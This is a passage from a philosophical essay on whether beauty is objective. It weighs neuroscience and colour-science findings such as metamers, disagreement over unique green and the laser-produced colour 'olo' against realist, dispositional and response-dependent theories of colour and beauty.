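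This reply has a drawback, which Adam Pautz acknowledges in *Naïve Realism v Representationalism* even though he defends representationalism. When you look at a ripe tomato in good light, it seems as if the tomato's own redness makes your experience the way it is. Representationalists have to deny this, because they think you could have the same experience with no tomato there. On their view, the painting may have been beautiful and may have caused the woman's experience, but its beauty was not part of that experience.

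Disjunctivists reject step 2 instead. They think that perceiving and hallucinating are different kinds of state even when people can't tell them apart, just as, in Austin's example, a lemon and a bar of soap that looks like one are different kinds of thing. French and Phillips add that even if a dreamer can't tell that she isn't awake, a person who is awake may be able to tell that she isn't dreaming.

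Disjunctivists can also accept that the brain does the same processing in both cases. French and Phillips borrow a comparison from the philosopher John Campbell, who imagines a sheet of glass that has to keep adjusting to stay transparent. The adjustments are complicated, but their purpose is to let us see what is on the other side, not to put a picture on the glass.

M. G. F. Martin defends disjunctivism but recognised that it faces a serious difficulty, which philosophers call *screening off*. Suppose a man gets dizzy after drinking wine, and equally dizzy the next night after drinking the same amount of alcohol in beer. The alcohol is enough to explain his dizziness on both nights, so it screens off the wine, meaning that the fact that he drank wine on the first night adds nothing to the explanation.

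The brain might screen off the painting in the same way. If the woman's brain state is enough to explain what her experience is like in the dark room, it should also be enough when she is in front of the painting, since her brain state is the same. The painting would then be as irrelevant as the wine. Disjunctivists could still say that perceiving and hallucinating are different kinds of state, but the difference would no longer help explain what perceiving is like.

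Martin responds that there is nothing more to what the hallucination is like than that the woman can't tell it apart, by reflection, from seeing the painting. This explanation relies on what seeing the painting is like, so it can't show that the painting is irrelevant to that experience. A plastic owl may scare pigeons because they can't tell it from a real owl, but this doesn't fully explain why real owls scare them.

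Martin's account seems to leave something out. Something seemed to appear to the patient who saw a face with his eyes closed, so he had not merely failed to notice that he wasn't seeing one. Disjunctivists also have to accept, as Epstein points out, that people can be wrong about what their own experiences are like.

Representationalism is probably the easier of the two views to accept, because it explains hallucinations and perceptions in the same way. But a defender of objective beauty doesn't have to choose between the two views, since the painting can be beautiful on either one.

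### Smells and brain activity

Pautz has a different argument against naïve realism, based on ordinary perception rather than hallucination. It is probably the strongest current argument that the qualities we experience depend on the brain. In several of the senses, the similarities between our experiences match the similarities between the brain's responses better than they match the similarities between the physical causes.

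In *Naïve Realism and the Science of Sensory Consciousness*, Pautz discusses the chemicals citral, R-limonene and R-carvone. Citral and R-limonene smell of citrus, and R-carvone smells of mint. But R-limonene's structure is, if anything, more like R-carvone's than citral's. For instance, R-limonene and R-carvone both contain a ring of carbon atoms, and citral doesn't.

In 2009, Howard and colleagues scanned the brains of people smelling these and other chemicals. They mapped the patterns of activity in the posterior piriform cortex, which processes smells, using multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together. This map closely matched the map of how similar the chemicals smelled.

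| Pair | Chemical structure | Smell | Brain response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limonene and citral | Less similar | More similar | More similar |
| Limonene and carvone | More similar | Less similar | Less similar |

Loudness is also poorly matched to its physical cause. A sound usually has to become about ten times as intense to seem twice as loud. Pautz cites evidence that total activity in the auditory system predicts loudness much more directly.

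A naïve realist might explain the match between experience and brain activity by saying that similar things cause similar brain responses and similar experiences. Pautz replies with an example from speech. The sounds "da" and "ta" differ in the delay between the first release of air and the vibration of the vocal cords. If researchers gradually lengthen this delay, listeners keep hearing "da" until it reaches about 30 milliseconds, and then they suddenly hear "ta". In 2010, Chang and colleagues studied brain activity during this kind of effect, using a different series of sounds that changed gradually from "ba" through "da" to "ga". Activity in part of the temporal lobe changed in steps that matched the syllables people heard. Because the sounds changed gradually, they can't explain why the experience and the brain activity both jumped.

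Pautz then imagines that you have a twin whose nose detects the same chemicals as yours, but whose brain responds to limonene in much the way yours responds to carvone. The evidence suggests that limonene would smell minty to your twin. But according to what he calls *basic* naïve realism, limonene has a smell of its own, which you both detect, so it should smell the same to both of you. If it would smell minty to your twin, basic naïve realism is false.

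Pautz concludes that smells, colours and degrees of loudness did not exist before there were creatures to experience them. He argues that otherwise there would have to be a long list of arbitrary laws, including one that turns "da" into "ta" at 30 milliseconds whether or not anyone is listening. He says he would take objective smells more seriously if scientists had found a simple rule connecting molecules with smells.

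But this conclusion comes in two versions. In one, a lemon does smell of citrus because it normally causes people to have that experience, which makes the smell response-dependent. In the other, which Pautz prefers, things only seem to have the smells and colours we experience. The experiments do not favour either version, so someone who accepts all of the evidence can still say that lemons smell of citrus.

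### Replies to the argument from science

French and Phillips think naïve realists can accept that the brain makes a difference. They argue that what an experience is like depends partly on *how* we perceive a thing, not just on which of its qualities we perceive. A red car looks orange under a street lamp, although we still see the same red paint. Similarly, you and your twin might smell the same quality in different ways. Pautz objects that if limonene has one true smell and different creatures smell it differently, we have no explanation of why our way of smelling it should be the correct one.

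Epstein also opposes naïve realism, but he doubts that the experiments refute it. One of his objections is that similarity depends on what we compare. A whale is like a shark in shape and like a cow in how it feeds its young. The brain responses matched the smells only after a complicated analysis, and a simpler analysis that averaged activity across the whole region found no substantial differences between the smells. If we allow complicated measures of similarity for brains, we should allow them for molecules too. Epstein points out that in 2017 Keller and colleagues used machine learning to predict how molecules smell from their structure.

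This is a good reply to the claim that smells have no systematic connection with chemistry. But it helps naïve realists less than it seems to, because the models were trained on people's descriptions of smells. The pattern they found in the molecules may just be the one that human noses and brains respond to. A model trained on vultures' reactions would probably find a different pattern in the same molecules, and we couldn't tell from the chemistry which pattern was the real smell.

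### Does the argument extend to beauty?

Pautz begins one version of his argument with the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that the prettiness of flowers is a product of our nervous system. But the experiments he discusses are about smell, sound, colour and pain. To extend the argument to beauty, we would need to know that experiences of beauty match brain activity well but the features of beautiful things badly.

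Brain scans such as Ishizu and Zeki's provide some evidence of the first match. But every theory of beauty predicts a match of this kind, since people need their brains whether they perceive beauty or project it. Some matches are also trivial. If participants press one button for "beautiful" with the right hand and another for "ugly" with the left, activity in the regions that control their hands will predict their answers almost perfectly.

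Beauty doesn't match simple physical features, but this doesn't show that it is in the brain. If someone copies a portrait but moves one corner of the mouth by three millimetres, the copy may look ridiculous, while an accurate copy at half the size may be as beautiful as the original. The validity of a proof is similar. Changing one minus sign can make a valid proof invalid, while translating the whole proof into Portuguese leaves it valid, and nobody concludes from this that validity is in the brain.

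We can explain why the minus sign matters in the proof, but nothing about the sound explains why "ta" should begin at 30 milliseconds. So we should ask whether we can explain, from the work itself, why a small change makes it less beautiful. Critics often try to do this, for example by saying that the new mouth doesn't fit the expression in the eyes. A sceptic could answer that the fit matters only because of how humans respond to faces. That is plausible for portraits, but a similar answer is less plausible for proofs.

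The imaginary twin has real counterparts, such as the radio announcer and the people who took levodopa. The music was the same as before, but their enjoyment of it changed. This is a problem for the view that an experience of beauty consists *entirely* in being presented with features of the work, but not for a response-dependent view.

Better evidence for a brain-only account would require comparing people's ratings with both their brain activity and the works. Researchers could ask people to rate several hundred unfamiliar paintings, then try to predict each person's ratings of new paintings from the paintings themselves. They would have to consider how the parts of a painting fit together, not just simple features such as brightness. They could also record the same people's brain activity while they looked at the paintings without rating them, so that the activity didn't just reflect an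 answer they were about to give.

If the paintings were useless for predicting even one person's ratings, but brain activity predicted them well, this would suggest that people's experiences of beauty have little to do with what they are looking at. The case would be stronger if stimulating one part of the brain made a painting, a brick wall and a bus ticket all look beautiful but otherwise unchanged, just as the rainbows appeared over objects that otherwise looked the same. The stimulation alone would show only that surgeons can produce an experience of beauty artificially. Together, the two results would suggest that ordinary experiences of beauty arise in a similar way.

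If the paintings did predict the ratings, this would count against a brain-only account. But it wouldn't show that beauty is mind-independent, for the same reason that the models of smell don't show that smells are. The researchers might only have found which paintings have the power to please these viewers.

Pautz's argument could also affect beauty indirectly. The harbour painting is beautiful partly because of its colours. If those colours are response-dependent, then the beauty that comes from them can't be mind-independent, and if nothing has any colour, then nothing is beautiful because of its colour. This matters a great deal for most paintings, but not for a proof, whose beauty doesn't depend on colour. A marble statue may be less affected because its beauty depends more on shape, although Pautz thinks the brain also contributes to how we experience space.

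## Are colours real, given what vision science has found?

Philosophers who think beauty depends partly on the perceiver often compare it with colour. The comparison could also help a sceptic, because many scientists think objects aren't really coloured. Semir Zeki, for instance, wrote in 1983 that the nervous system constructs colour, which he called "a property of the brain, not the world outside". Byrne and Hilbert quote this passage and several like it in *Color realism and color science* (2003), but they argue that tomatoes really are red.

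### Primary and secondary qualities

Galileo thought that tastes, smells and colours exist only in consciousness, and that "if the living creatures were removed, all these qualities would be wiped away". He did not think this about shape or motion.

The English philosopher John Locke made a similar distinction in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Shape, size, motion and solidity are *primary qualities*, which a thing has in itself and which explain how it affects other things. Colours, tastes and smells are *secondary qualities*, which are powers to produce sensations in us. Locke pointed out that pounding an almond changes its colour and taste, although the pestle can only rearrange the almond's parts. He concluded that the colour and taste depend on how those parts are arranged.

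Locke accepted that a marigold has a power to make us see yellow, and that this power comes from the flower's own structure, but he denied that anything in the flower resembles the yellow we experience. People sometimes remember him as saying that colours are only in the mind, which is half right at most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997) attributes a similar double view to Descartes, who thought we could go on talking about coloured objects as long as we didn't take the words in their ordinary sense.

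If beauty is like colour, Galileo's view implies that the harbour painting has no beauty, just as it has no blue, while Locke's view allows it to have both, as powers to affect people who look at it.

### Different lights that look the same

Modern science has made the connection between light and colour look much less direct. Most people have three types of cone, the cells at the back of the eye that make colour vision possible. L cones respond most to long wavelengths, M cones to medium wavelengths and S cones to short ones. Each type responds to a wide range of wavelengths, so you can't tell from its response alone which wavelength caused it. Two physically different lights will therefore look the same if each type of cone responds equally to both, and such lights are called *metamers*.

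Suppose a pure yellow light produces 60 units of response in the L cones and 40 in the M cones, with almost none in the S cones. A mixture of red and green light can produce the same total (the numbers are invented):

| Light | L cones | M cones |
|---|---|---|
| Pure yellow | 60 | 40 |
| Red | 40 | 10 |
| Green | 20 | 30 |
| Red and green together | 60 | 40 |

Phone screens rely on this effect to make a lemon look yellow while giving off mostly red and green light. Surfaces can be metamers too. Byrne and Hilbert show four that reflect very different mixtures of wavelengths but would match under the same lamp. Two such surfaces may stop matching under a different lamp, which is why a jacket and trousers can match in a shop and clash outside.

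Metamers refute the simple idea that each colour is one wavelength or one mixture of wavelengths. Colour could still be physical, since physically different things can have a property in common. But without the kind of cones we have, we would have no reason to group these lights together.

### Pure green and the dress

People with normal colour vision also disagree about colours. Most greens look slightly bluish or slightly yellowish, but one shade, which researchers call *unique green*, looks neither. Researchers can find it by asking someone to adjust a light until it has no trace of blue or yellow. In a 1968 experiment that Byrne and Hilbert describe, 50 people's choices of unique green ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. A light only 15 nanometres away from a person's choice looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person.

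*Locating the Unique Hues* (Allen 2010) discusses a later study by Schefrin and Werner in which people's choices for unique green ranged from 488 to 536 nanometres, about 16% of the visible spectrum. The choices for unique blue ranged from 465 to 495, so some people's pure green was other people's pure blue. These differences were not due to carelessness, since the same person usually chooses wavelengths within 10 nanometres of each other, and some people stay within 2.

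However, Allen gives good reasons to think that the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. People's choices for pure green vary unusually widely, whereas their choices for pure yellow covered only about 7% of the spectrum. Our eyes are also bad at telling some green wavelengths apart, so a difference of about 9 nanometres in the green part of the spectrum looks only as large as a difference of 2.8 nanometres in the yellow part. When Wuerger and colleagues measured the differences by how large they looked, the differences between people were on average only 1.5 times as large as the differences between one person's choices on different occasions. And people who disagree about which light is pure green will usually agree that both lights are green.

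The photograph of a striped dress that spread online in 2015 produced a much more obvious disagreement. Some people saw the dress as blue and black, and others as white and gold. The usual explanation is that the photograph gives few clues about the lighting. People who take the dress to be in bluish shadow discount the blue and see white, while people who take it to be in bright, yellowish light see blue.

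Anyone could settle this dispute by looking at the dress in daylight, and it was blue and black. The people who saw white and gold were wrong about the dress, even though their eyes were working normally. Nobody can settle the dispute about unique green in this way, since the participants are already looking at the light in good conditions.

### A colour that ordinary light can't produce

The sensitivity of M cones overlaps with that of L and S cones, so any ordinary light that affects M cones also affects at least one of the other types. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (2025), Fong, Doyle and colleagues tried to stimulate only the M cones by aiming a laser at them one at a time.

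The researchers first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each participant's eye and identified each one's type. While the participant stared at a fixed point, their equipment tracked the eye's tiny movements and delivered about 100,000 pulses of laser light per second to the chosen cones. The participant saw a coloured square off to one side of that point, a little less than twice as wide as the full Moon appears.

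When Fong and colleagues aimed the pulses only at M cones, the square looked blue-green and more intense than any blue-green the participants had seen. The researchers named the colour "olo". To test whether it was new, they asked participants to match it with nearly pure light of a single wavelength, which is the most intense blue-green that ordinary light can produce. All the participants had to make olo paler by adding white light before the two matched. They rated olo's intensity at 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the ordinary light.

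The experiment had only five participants, but they made 222 colour matches, and the control was convincing. When Fong and colleagues deliberately aimed each pulse two cones away from its target, the square went back to the laser's usual colour. They estimate that even in the main experiment, neighbouring cones caught about two-thirds of the light, so a pure olo would presumably look even stranger.

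Metamers are different lights that look the same, whereas this experiment made a single laser light, which normally looks green, look orange, yellow or blue-green depending on which cones it hit. So the colour we see depends on what happens in our eyes as well as on which wavelengths arrive. But someone who thinks that grass is really green can accept this and say that olo is an illusion, and that an illusion produced by a laser is no evidence that people are mistaken about grass.

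### Are colours alike in different brains?

Recent evidence suggests that people's brains don't represent colours in completely different ways. If they did, our agreement about the colour of grass might seem a matter of luck. According to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025), Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels scanned people looking at red, green and yellow rings and trained a computer program to identify the colour from their brain activity. They then tested the program on people whose responses to colour had not been used to train it, using only black and white patterns to line up one brain with another. The program still reliably identified the colours these people were seeing.

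Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way* notes that the experiment tested only 15 people, all with normal colour vision, on three colours at two levels of brightness. It therefore didn't test the fine distinctions about which people with normal colour vision disagree. Bannert warned that the result doesn't show that one person's red looks the same as another's. Two people could have similar patterns of brain activity but different experiences, although this would be surprising if experiences depend on brain activity in the same way in everyone.

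*Gamma oscillations provide a stable geometric scaffold for color representation*, published in 2026, describes a stable pattern for colour in part of the visual system of two monkeys, whereas the patterns for shape differed between them. Two monkeys are not much evidence. But if the result held generally, it would be a problem for anyone who thinks that differences between brains make a quality unreal, because they would have more reason to call shape unreal than colour.

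### Five theories of colour

Philosophers have proposed at least five accounts of what it is for something to be coloured. They mostly accept the same experimental results, but disagree about what, if anything, a person gets right by calling grass green.

| Theory | What makes grass green | Who is right when people disagree about unique green |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | Nothing, because grass isn't green | Nobody |
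| Physicalism | The way its surface reflects light | At most one side, and we may never know which |
| Dispositionalism | Its power to look green to typical people in good light | Possibly nobody |
| Relationalism | Its relation to a particular perceiver in particular conditions | Both |
| Primitivism | A simple quality that we can see | One side, or both if a thing can have several colours |

The American philosopher C. L. Hardin defends eliminativism. In *Physicalism and objective colour*, Levine (1998) summarises Hardin's view as the claim that there are experiences of colour but no coloured objects. Eliminativists can easily accept metamers and olo, because they think there are no real colours for our experiences to match. Hardin's main argument is that we would have to choose which observers and conditions reveal a thing's true colour, and that any choice would be arbitrary.

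One objection to eliminativism is that talking about colours is very useful. We pick ripe tomatoes by their colour and stop at red lights. An eliminativist can reply that things only need to *look* coloured for this to work. We can play chess with two sets of pieces that look different, even if neither has the colour it seems to have. This is a good reply, but it shows only that we could manage without real colours. Eliminativists still have to show that the other theories of colour fail.

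Even if eliminativists are right that tomatoes aren't red, it doesn't follow that the redness is in the brain. Byrne and Hilbert point out that an experience of a tomato is not itself red, just as the word "red" isn't. Nothing in the brain turns red when someone looks at a tomato. The same objection applies to the claim by Nadal, Gallardo and Marty that beauty is an attribute of our experience. People do talk about beautiful experiences, but the woman with the harbour painting was admiring the painting itself. Even if it wasn't beautiful, that wouldn't make her brain beautiful.

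Byrne and Hilbert are physicalists who think that a colour is a type of *reflectance*, the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength. This fits well with colour constancy, because a tomato's reflectance, like its apparent colour, stays roughly the same when the lighting changes. Metamers are not a serious problem, because a type can include many different reflectances. These may have nothing in common that would interest a physicist, but they still belong to the type. Similarly, whether a parcel fits through my neighbour's letterbox is not a matter of opinion, even though the things that fit are a very mixed collection.

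Some philosophers object that reflectances are not related to each other in the way colours are. Purple looks more like blue than like green, and orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, but graphs of the corresponding reflectances don't show these relations. Byrne and Hilbert reply that we see things as having different *proportions* of red, yellow, green and blue. In a simplified version of their account, a surface has some red if, in evenly balanced light, it would reflect light that affects L cones more than M cones (L − M is above zero), and some green if the light would affect M cones more. It has some yellow if L + M is greater than S, and some blue if it is less. Purple and blue things are then alike in having a large proportion of blue. This may answer the objection, but it describes surfaces in terms of their effects on human eyes. The surfaces would have had these properties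 even if humans had never existed, but nobody would have had a reason to single them out.

The disagreement about unique green is probably a more serious problem for physicalists. If a chip looks pure green to one person and slightly yellowish to another, physicalists need to explain what could make one of them right. Byrne and Hilbert answer that if the chip is pure green, the first person is right, even if we can never find out. They compare this with a common eye condition that makes people misjudge whether a surface is facing them directly, which nobody takes to show that surfaces face no direction at all. But they acknowledge that we can check which way a surface faces by other means, while we have no independent test for colour. There may be a fact here that nobody can discover, but the comparison with direction gives us little reason to believe there is.

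On the dispositional theory, which philosophers often trace to Locke, a thing is green if it has the power to look green to typical people in good light. So metamers are the same colour in certain conditions because they have the same power, and the dress is blue because it looks blue in daylight. Hardin objects that any choice of who counts as typical is arbitrary. If everyone who passes the standard colour vision tests counts, no chip looks pure green to all of them, so no chip is pure green, even though some are yellowish green and others bluish green.

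A dispositionalist could reply that many ordinary powers are vague in this way. A wet marble floor is slippery because people tend to slip on it, and we don't need to decide which people and which shoes count. There may be no fact about whether a slightly damp floor is slippery, but the wet one still is. Likewise, there may be no fact about which chip is *pure* green, but grass is still green. I think this is a fairly good reply, but it gives up the idea that every question about colour has a correct answer.

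Jonathan Cohen, a relationalist, doesn't have to choose typical people. On his view, things are green only for a certain kind of perceiver in certain conditions, as a berry can be poisonous to humans and harmless to deer. The chip is pure green for one person and yellowish green for the other, and both see it correctly. Cohen can describe olo just as easily, since the square is olo for someone whose M cones the laser is hitting.

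But Byrne and Hilbert (2017), in *Color Relationalism and Relativism*, argue that this produces far too many colours. How a banana looks can depend on the fruit next to it and on what you were looking at a moment ago. If each such condition is part of the colour, then you see a new colour whenever you glance at a white wall and back at the banana, even if the banana looks the same. Cohen replies that ordinary words such as "yellow" pick out broader properties, roughly being yellow for the people and conditions that matter in the conversation, which explains how we can agree that bananas are yellow. However, if someone calls a lemon pure yellow and the relevant people are normal perceivers in general, the claim is false on this account, because normal perceivers disagree. Cohen's theory was meant to make both sides of such a disagreement right, but it seems to do this only for their perceptions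 and not for their statements.

The philosopher John Campbell defends primitivism, the view that green is a simple quality of the grass, different from its reflectance, and that we learn what it is like by looking. This view is the closest to how colour ordinarily seems to most of us. The main objection is that the quality doesn't seem to cause anything. The surface reflects light, the light affects our cones and our brains respond, so a complete explanation of why grass looks green apparently doesn't need to mention that it is green. Primitivists reply that one event can have explanations at several levels. It can be true that a driver stopped because the light was red, even though a physicist could describe the same events without using the word "red". This example shows that two explanations can both be correct, but not that the redness is something in addition to the physical facts.

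Primitivists have as much difficulty as physicalists with unique green. Some say that a chip can have several colours at once and that different people see different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this strikes some philosophers as desperate, although it is hard to refute.

Only one of these five theories implies that grass isn't green, and none of the experiments requires us to accept that theory. The experiments do make it hard to believe that colours are both entirely independent of us and exactly as each of us sees them. A sceptic about beauty therefore can't treat colour as a question that science has already settled.

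### How beauty differs from colour

Beauty resembles colour in several ways. We usually discover it by looking or listening, and it seems to be in the thing rather than in us. What people see varies with their bodies and circumstances, and we have no instrument that could show everyone's experience of it to be wrong. So someone who thinks colours are powers to affect typical people might say the same about beauty.

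But beauty depends on other qualities that we perceive, whereas colour doesn't. Two mugs can be alike in every other visible way and differ in colour. It would be very odd to say that two paintings look exactly alike in their colours, shapes and arrangement but that only one looks beautiful. This also explains how losing his colour vision could by itself spoil the colour-blind painter's work for him, even if he lost no separate ability to see beauty.

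Partly because of this, we can give reasons for finding something beautiful. If a friend doesn't see what is good about the harbour painting, the woman's brother might point out how the curve of the sea wall leads to a single lit window, and the friend might then come to like it. If two people disagree about unique green, neither has anything to point to. A scientist could explain why the light looks yellowish to one of them, but that would be a fact about the person's eyes, not a reason to see the light as yellowish. Disputes about beauty may be more common than disputes about colour, but they are easier to discuss usefully.

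Relying on this too heavily would be a mistake, because people are good at inventing reasons for what they already like. The brother might have praised the sea wall just as warmly if it had led nowhere. Still, reasons provide some check on a judgement of beauty, because other people can look at the painting and see whether it has the features he mentions and whether noticing them makes any difference.

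People who find something beautiful also tend to feel that it deserves their admiration. Grass, by contrast, doesn't deserve to be seen as green. A man who can't tell red from green is missing something, but he isn't failing to give tomatoes a response they deserve. Someone who walks through a great cathedral looking only at their phone does seem to be failing in that way.

This makes the simplest dispositional theory much less attractive for beauty than for colour. If nearly everyone sees grass as green in daylight, there is little more to ask about whether it is green. But if nearly everyone enjoys an advertising jingle, we can still ask whether it is any good. A theory of beauty, unlike a theory of colour, has to explain this further question or explain it away. A sceptic could therefore accept that grass is green and still deny that anything is beautiful, on the grounds that no fact about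 a painting or its viewers could make it *deserve* admiration.

Someone who suddenly can't see green has to rely on other people or on instruments to find out which things are green, but the woman who had the stroke can still see the sea wall and the lit window. She may even be able to explain correctly to a visitor why the painting is beautiful, while feeling nothing when she looks at it.

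## Which theories of beauty would the argument refute?

Whether changes in the brain threaten beauty depends on which theory of beauty we accept. Philosophers' theories fall into roughly four families: robust realism, response-dependence, projectivism (and the closely related error theory) and relativism. The arguments from the brain don't refute any of the four outright, but the argument from distortion raises problems for some versions of them.

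A better test of these theories than the woman's stroke would change every viewer, because when only one changes, we can say that she is no longer a good judge of her painting and go on trusting everyone else. Suppose a drug gets into the world's water supply and permanently makes everyone find sunsets ugly. People still see the same reds and oranges, but a red sky now strikes them much as mould on bread does. The Sun and the atmosphere are unchanged. Have sunsets stopped being beautiful, has everyone lost the ability to perceive their beauty, or is there no fact here beyond the change in people?

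### Robust realism

Hanson (2018), in *Moral Realism, Aesthetic Realism, and the Asymmetry Claim*, defines realism about beauty as a combination of three claims:

1. Statements about beauty are attempts to state facts.
2. There really are such facts.
3. These facts do not depend on the attitudes of actual observers, on the attitudes those observers would have in ideal conditions, or on the attitudes of ideal observers.

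The third claim makes this realism robust. On this view, Venice would be beautiful even if nobody enjoyed it, and even if perfectly attentive and well-informed observers would not enjoy it. Observers can at best detect its beauty. Hanson says this view has few if any supporters, but argues that philosophers who accept the equivalent view about morality have no good reason to dismiss it.

According to robust realists, the drug has not changed sunsets. If they were beautiful before, they still are, but everyone has lost the ability to perceive their beauty. The argument from distortion can't refute this view, because robust realists never claimed that our responses would match the facts.

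In a well-known thought experiment in *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see. One was full of whatever we most admire, such as mountains, stars and sunsets, and the other was one heap of filth. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. His question was about value, but he assumed that a world could be beautiful unseen. That assumption doesn't require robust realism, since people who think beauty is a power to please us can say that the unseen world *would* please us if we saw it. To separate the two views, we need a case like Hanson's Venice, in which even ideal observers would feel nothing.

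Robust realists can also answer the worry that beauty often depends on colours, which may themselves be response-dependent. Hanson compares this with a cruel remark, which is wrong partly because it hurts someone's feelings. Moral realists accept that the wrongness depends partly on feelings, which are in the mind, but they deny that the remark is wrong because people *disapprove* of it. Similarly, a sunset's beauty could depend on how red it looks without depending on whether anyone admires it. Such beauty would not be strictly mind-independent, but it would still satisfy Hanson's definition.

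The more serious difficulty is how we could know which things are beautiful. After the drug, people feel as sure that sunsets are ugly as they once felt that sunsets were beautiful, and a robust realist has to allow that the drug might have corrected a mistake. In *Aesthetic non-naturalism*, Evers defends a version of robust realism on which beauty has no effects and empirical science can't study it. On this view, we need our eyes to find out how a sunset looks, but we don't need further observation to know that something that looks that way is beautiful. Evers explains that we nevertheless rely on pleasure because our pleasure in beautiful things seems objectively appropriate to us. But after the drug, people's disgust might seem just as appropriate to them, and if beauty has no effects, it didn't cause either response. So the argument from distortion doesn't refute the view, but debunking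 arguments seriously threaten it.

### Response-dependence

Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives a general form for response-dependent theories. Applied to beauty, it is:

*x* is beautiful = for any being of sort B, if *x* were presented to it under conditions C, it would respond in manner R.

A theory of beauty might say that a thing is beautiful if it gives a certain kind of pleasure to humans with normal senses who perceive it in good light with full attention. Someone who holds this theory expects beauty to involve the brain, since brains produce pleasure. Injuries to individuals aren't a problem for the theory either, since an injured person may no longer have normal senses.

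The sunset drug is a harder case because it changes what is normal. If B means whoever is normal at the time, sunsets have stopped being beautiful, even though nothing in the sky has changed. This is less strange than it sounds, since a key can also lose its power to open a door because someone has changed the lock.

But the theory then implies that we could make a landfill site beautiful by adding something to the water supply that changed people's reactions, without changing the site itself. Vallentyne discusses a similar problem about morality, which he calls "depraved reactions". If a change in the atmosphere made everyone approve of torturing people for fun, a theory of this kind would make torture permissible. We would prefer to say that the atmosphere had corrupted people, and many of us would want to say something similar about the landfill.

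### Beauty as a function of two arguments

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Mind Projection Fallacy*, on Read the Sequences, usefully illustrates what response-dependent theories leave open. It describes old science fiction magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists seem to have treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, like her height, without asking whether a monster with a different evolutionary history would find her attractive. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had coined the term *mind projection fallacy* for mistaking a feature of one's own mind for a feature of the world. His main example was probability. If you have seen the top card of a pack and I haven't, we should assign different probabilities to its being an ace, even though it is the same card.

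In Read the Sequences' *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, Yudkowsky puts the artist's mistake in mathematical notation. Attractiveness takes two inputs, or arguments, and returns a number from zero upwards:

Sexiness: Admirer, Entity → [0, ∞)

The artist, whom Yudkowsky calls Fred, treats it as if it took only one:

Sexiness: Entity → [0, ∞)

However, fixing the admirer turns the first kind of function into the second. Programmers call this *currying*. The function plus(2, 3) returns 5, but if we supply only the 2, we get a new function that adds 2 to any number. Similarly, if we supply only Fred, we get a function that takes just the woman and might return 5. The monster's function might return 0.01 for her and 3 for a slime mould. Fred and the monster can agree on all of these numbers.

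We can treat beauty in the same way, with invented scores out of 10:

| Admirer | Sunset | Starry sky | Mouldy bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| People before the drug | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| People after the drug | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Let B₁ and B₂ be the one-argument functions in the first and second rows. B₁(sunset) is 9 and B₁(mouldy bread) is 1, so sunsets and mouldy bread really do differ in B₁. Someone who glimpses a sunset through a filthy window could be wrong about its B₁ score. In the year after the drug, B₁(sunset) is still 9, although nobody cares about B₁ any more.

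So fixing the admirer gives us real differences between objects and the possibility of mistakes, which is much of what people want from objectivity. But it doesn't determine which function the word "beautiful" should stand for, since B₂, or even a function based on the preferences of wasps, is just as well defined as B₁.

The accusation of mind projection also does limited damage to objective beauty, because we can't accuse a robust realist of the fallacy unless we already know that beauty is more like attractiveness than like mass. Treating attractiveness as a one-argument function is a mistake because attractiveness depends on an admirer as well as the object, but mass can be treated that way without error.

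In *How Art Can Be Good* (2006), the programmer and essayist Paul Graham defines good art as art that is particularly successful at interesting its audience. Humans have a lot in common, such as an interest in faces, so he thinks being good art is as much a property of objects as "being toxic to humans" is. He thinks some things appeal to you and your friends, others to most humans, and a few perhaps to most beings that can feel anything. He expects that aliens would usually agree with us about which of two proofs was better.

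Graham doesn't think we could find the best art by taking a vote, because fame and artists' tricks distort people's judgements. But he takes the relevant audience to be "the set of all possible humans", which is too broad because it includes people who have taken the sunset drug. If good art had to engage all of them, a painting could fail to be good because of a drug that nobody has invented. Graham presumably means humans more or less as they are, which raises the question of why they should be the ones who count.

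### Fixing the standard to our present responses

*Rigid* response-dependence is designed to answer this question. On this view, a thing is beautiful if it has the power to please *us as we actually are now*, in good conditions. We judge every other time and every imaginary case by our present responses. Sunsets would still be beautiful after the drug because they please us now, and the landfill would still be ugly. People would have lost the ability to appreciate the sunsets.

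Vallentyne explains this with the example of water. Suppose "water" means stuff with the same chemical structure as the clear liquid that actually fills our rivers. That structure is H₂O. If some other clear liquid filled the rivers in a thousand years, it would not be water, even if people drank it and called it "water". We used our rivers to pick out the substance, but being in rivers is not part of what makes something water.

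One objection is that the rigid theory arbitrarily privileges our responses. Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value, roughly, as whatever we would be disposed to value in ideal conditions, and then asks who "we" are. People who had taken the drug could also adopt the rigid theory and tie "beautiful" to *their* present responses. They would say that sunsets are ugly, always were, and only seemed beautiful to us because we hadn't taken the drug. By their own standard, they would be right. In a somewhat similar real case, some seventeenth-century English writers described mountains as warts and deformities. It seems too easy to conclude that they were blind to the beauty of mountains just because their responses differed from ours.

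A defender might answer that everyone has to judge by their own views. When we say that torture would be wrong even if everyone came to approve of it, we are using our own moral views, and nobody calls that arrogant. This is true, but using our own views is different from claiming that our present responses *make* them correct. An astronomer can likewise rely on her own telescope, as she must, without defining a planet as whatever it shows.

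Vallentyne's main objection is that rigid theories hardly count as response-dependent. Suppose sunsets please us because their color changes gradually from yellow near the horizon to deep blue overhead. The rigid theory then identifies their beauty with this kind of feature, which sunsets would still have however our tastes changed. Our responses only helped us pick it out, just as the rivers helped us pick out H₂O. Vallentyne therefore regards rigid theories as a form of objectivism. Hanson would probably not accept them as robust realism, because our attitudes still determine which feature counts as beauty.

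### Causing a response and meriting it

John McDowell defends a rigid theory of values but adds a condition that avoids much of the arbitrariness. In *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006), he says that colours are powers to bring about certain responses, but that values are connected with responses that are "not merely elicited but merited". For example, nitrous oxide can make you laugh at a parking fine without making the fine funny, and a good joke merits laughter even if everyone who hears it is too tired to laugh.

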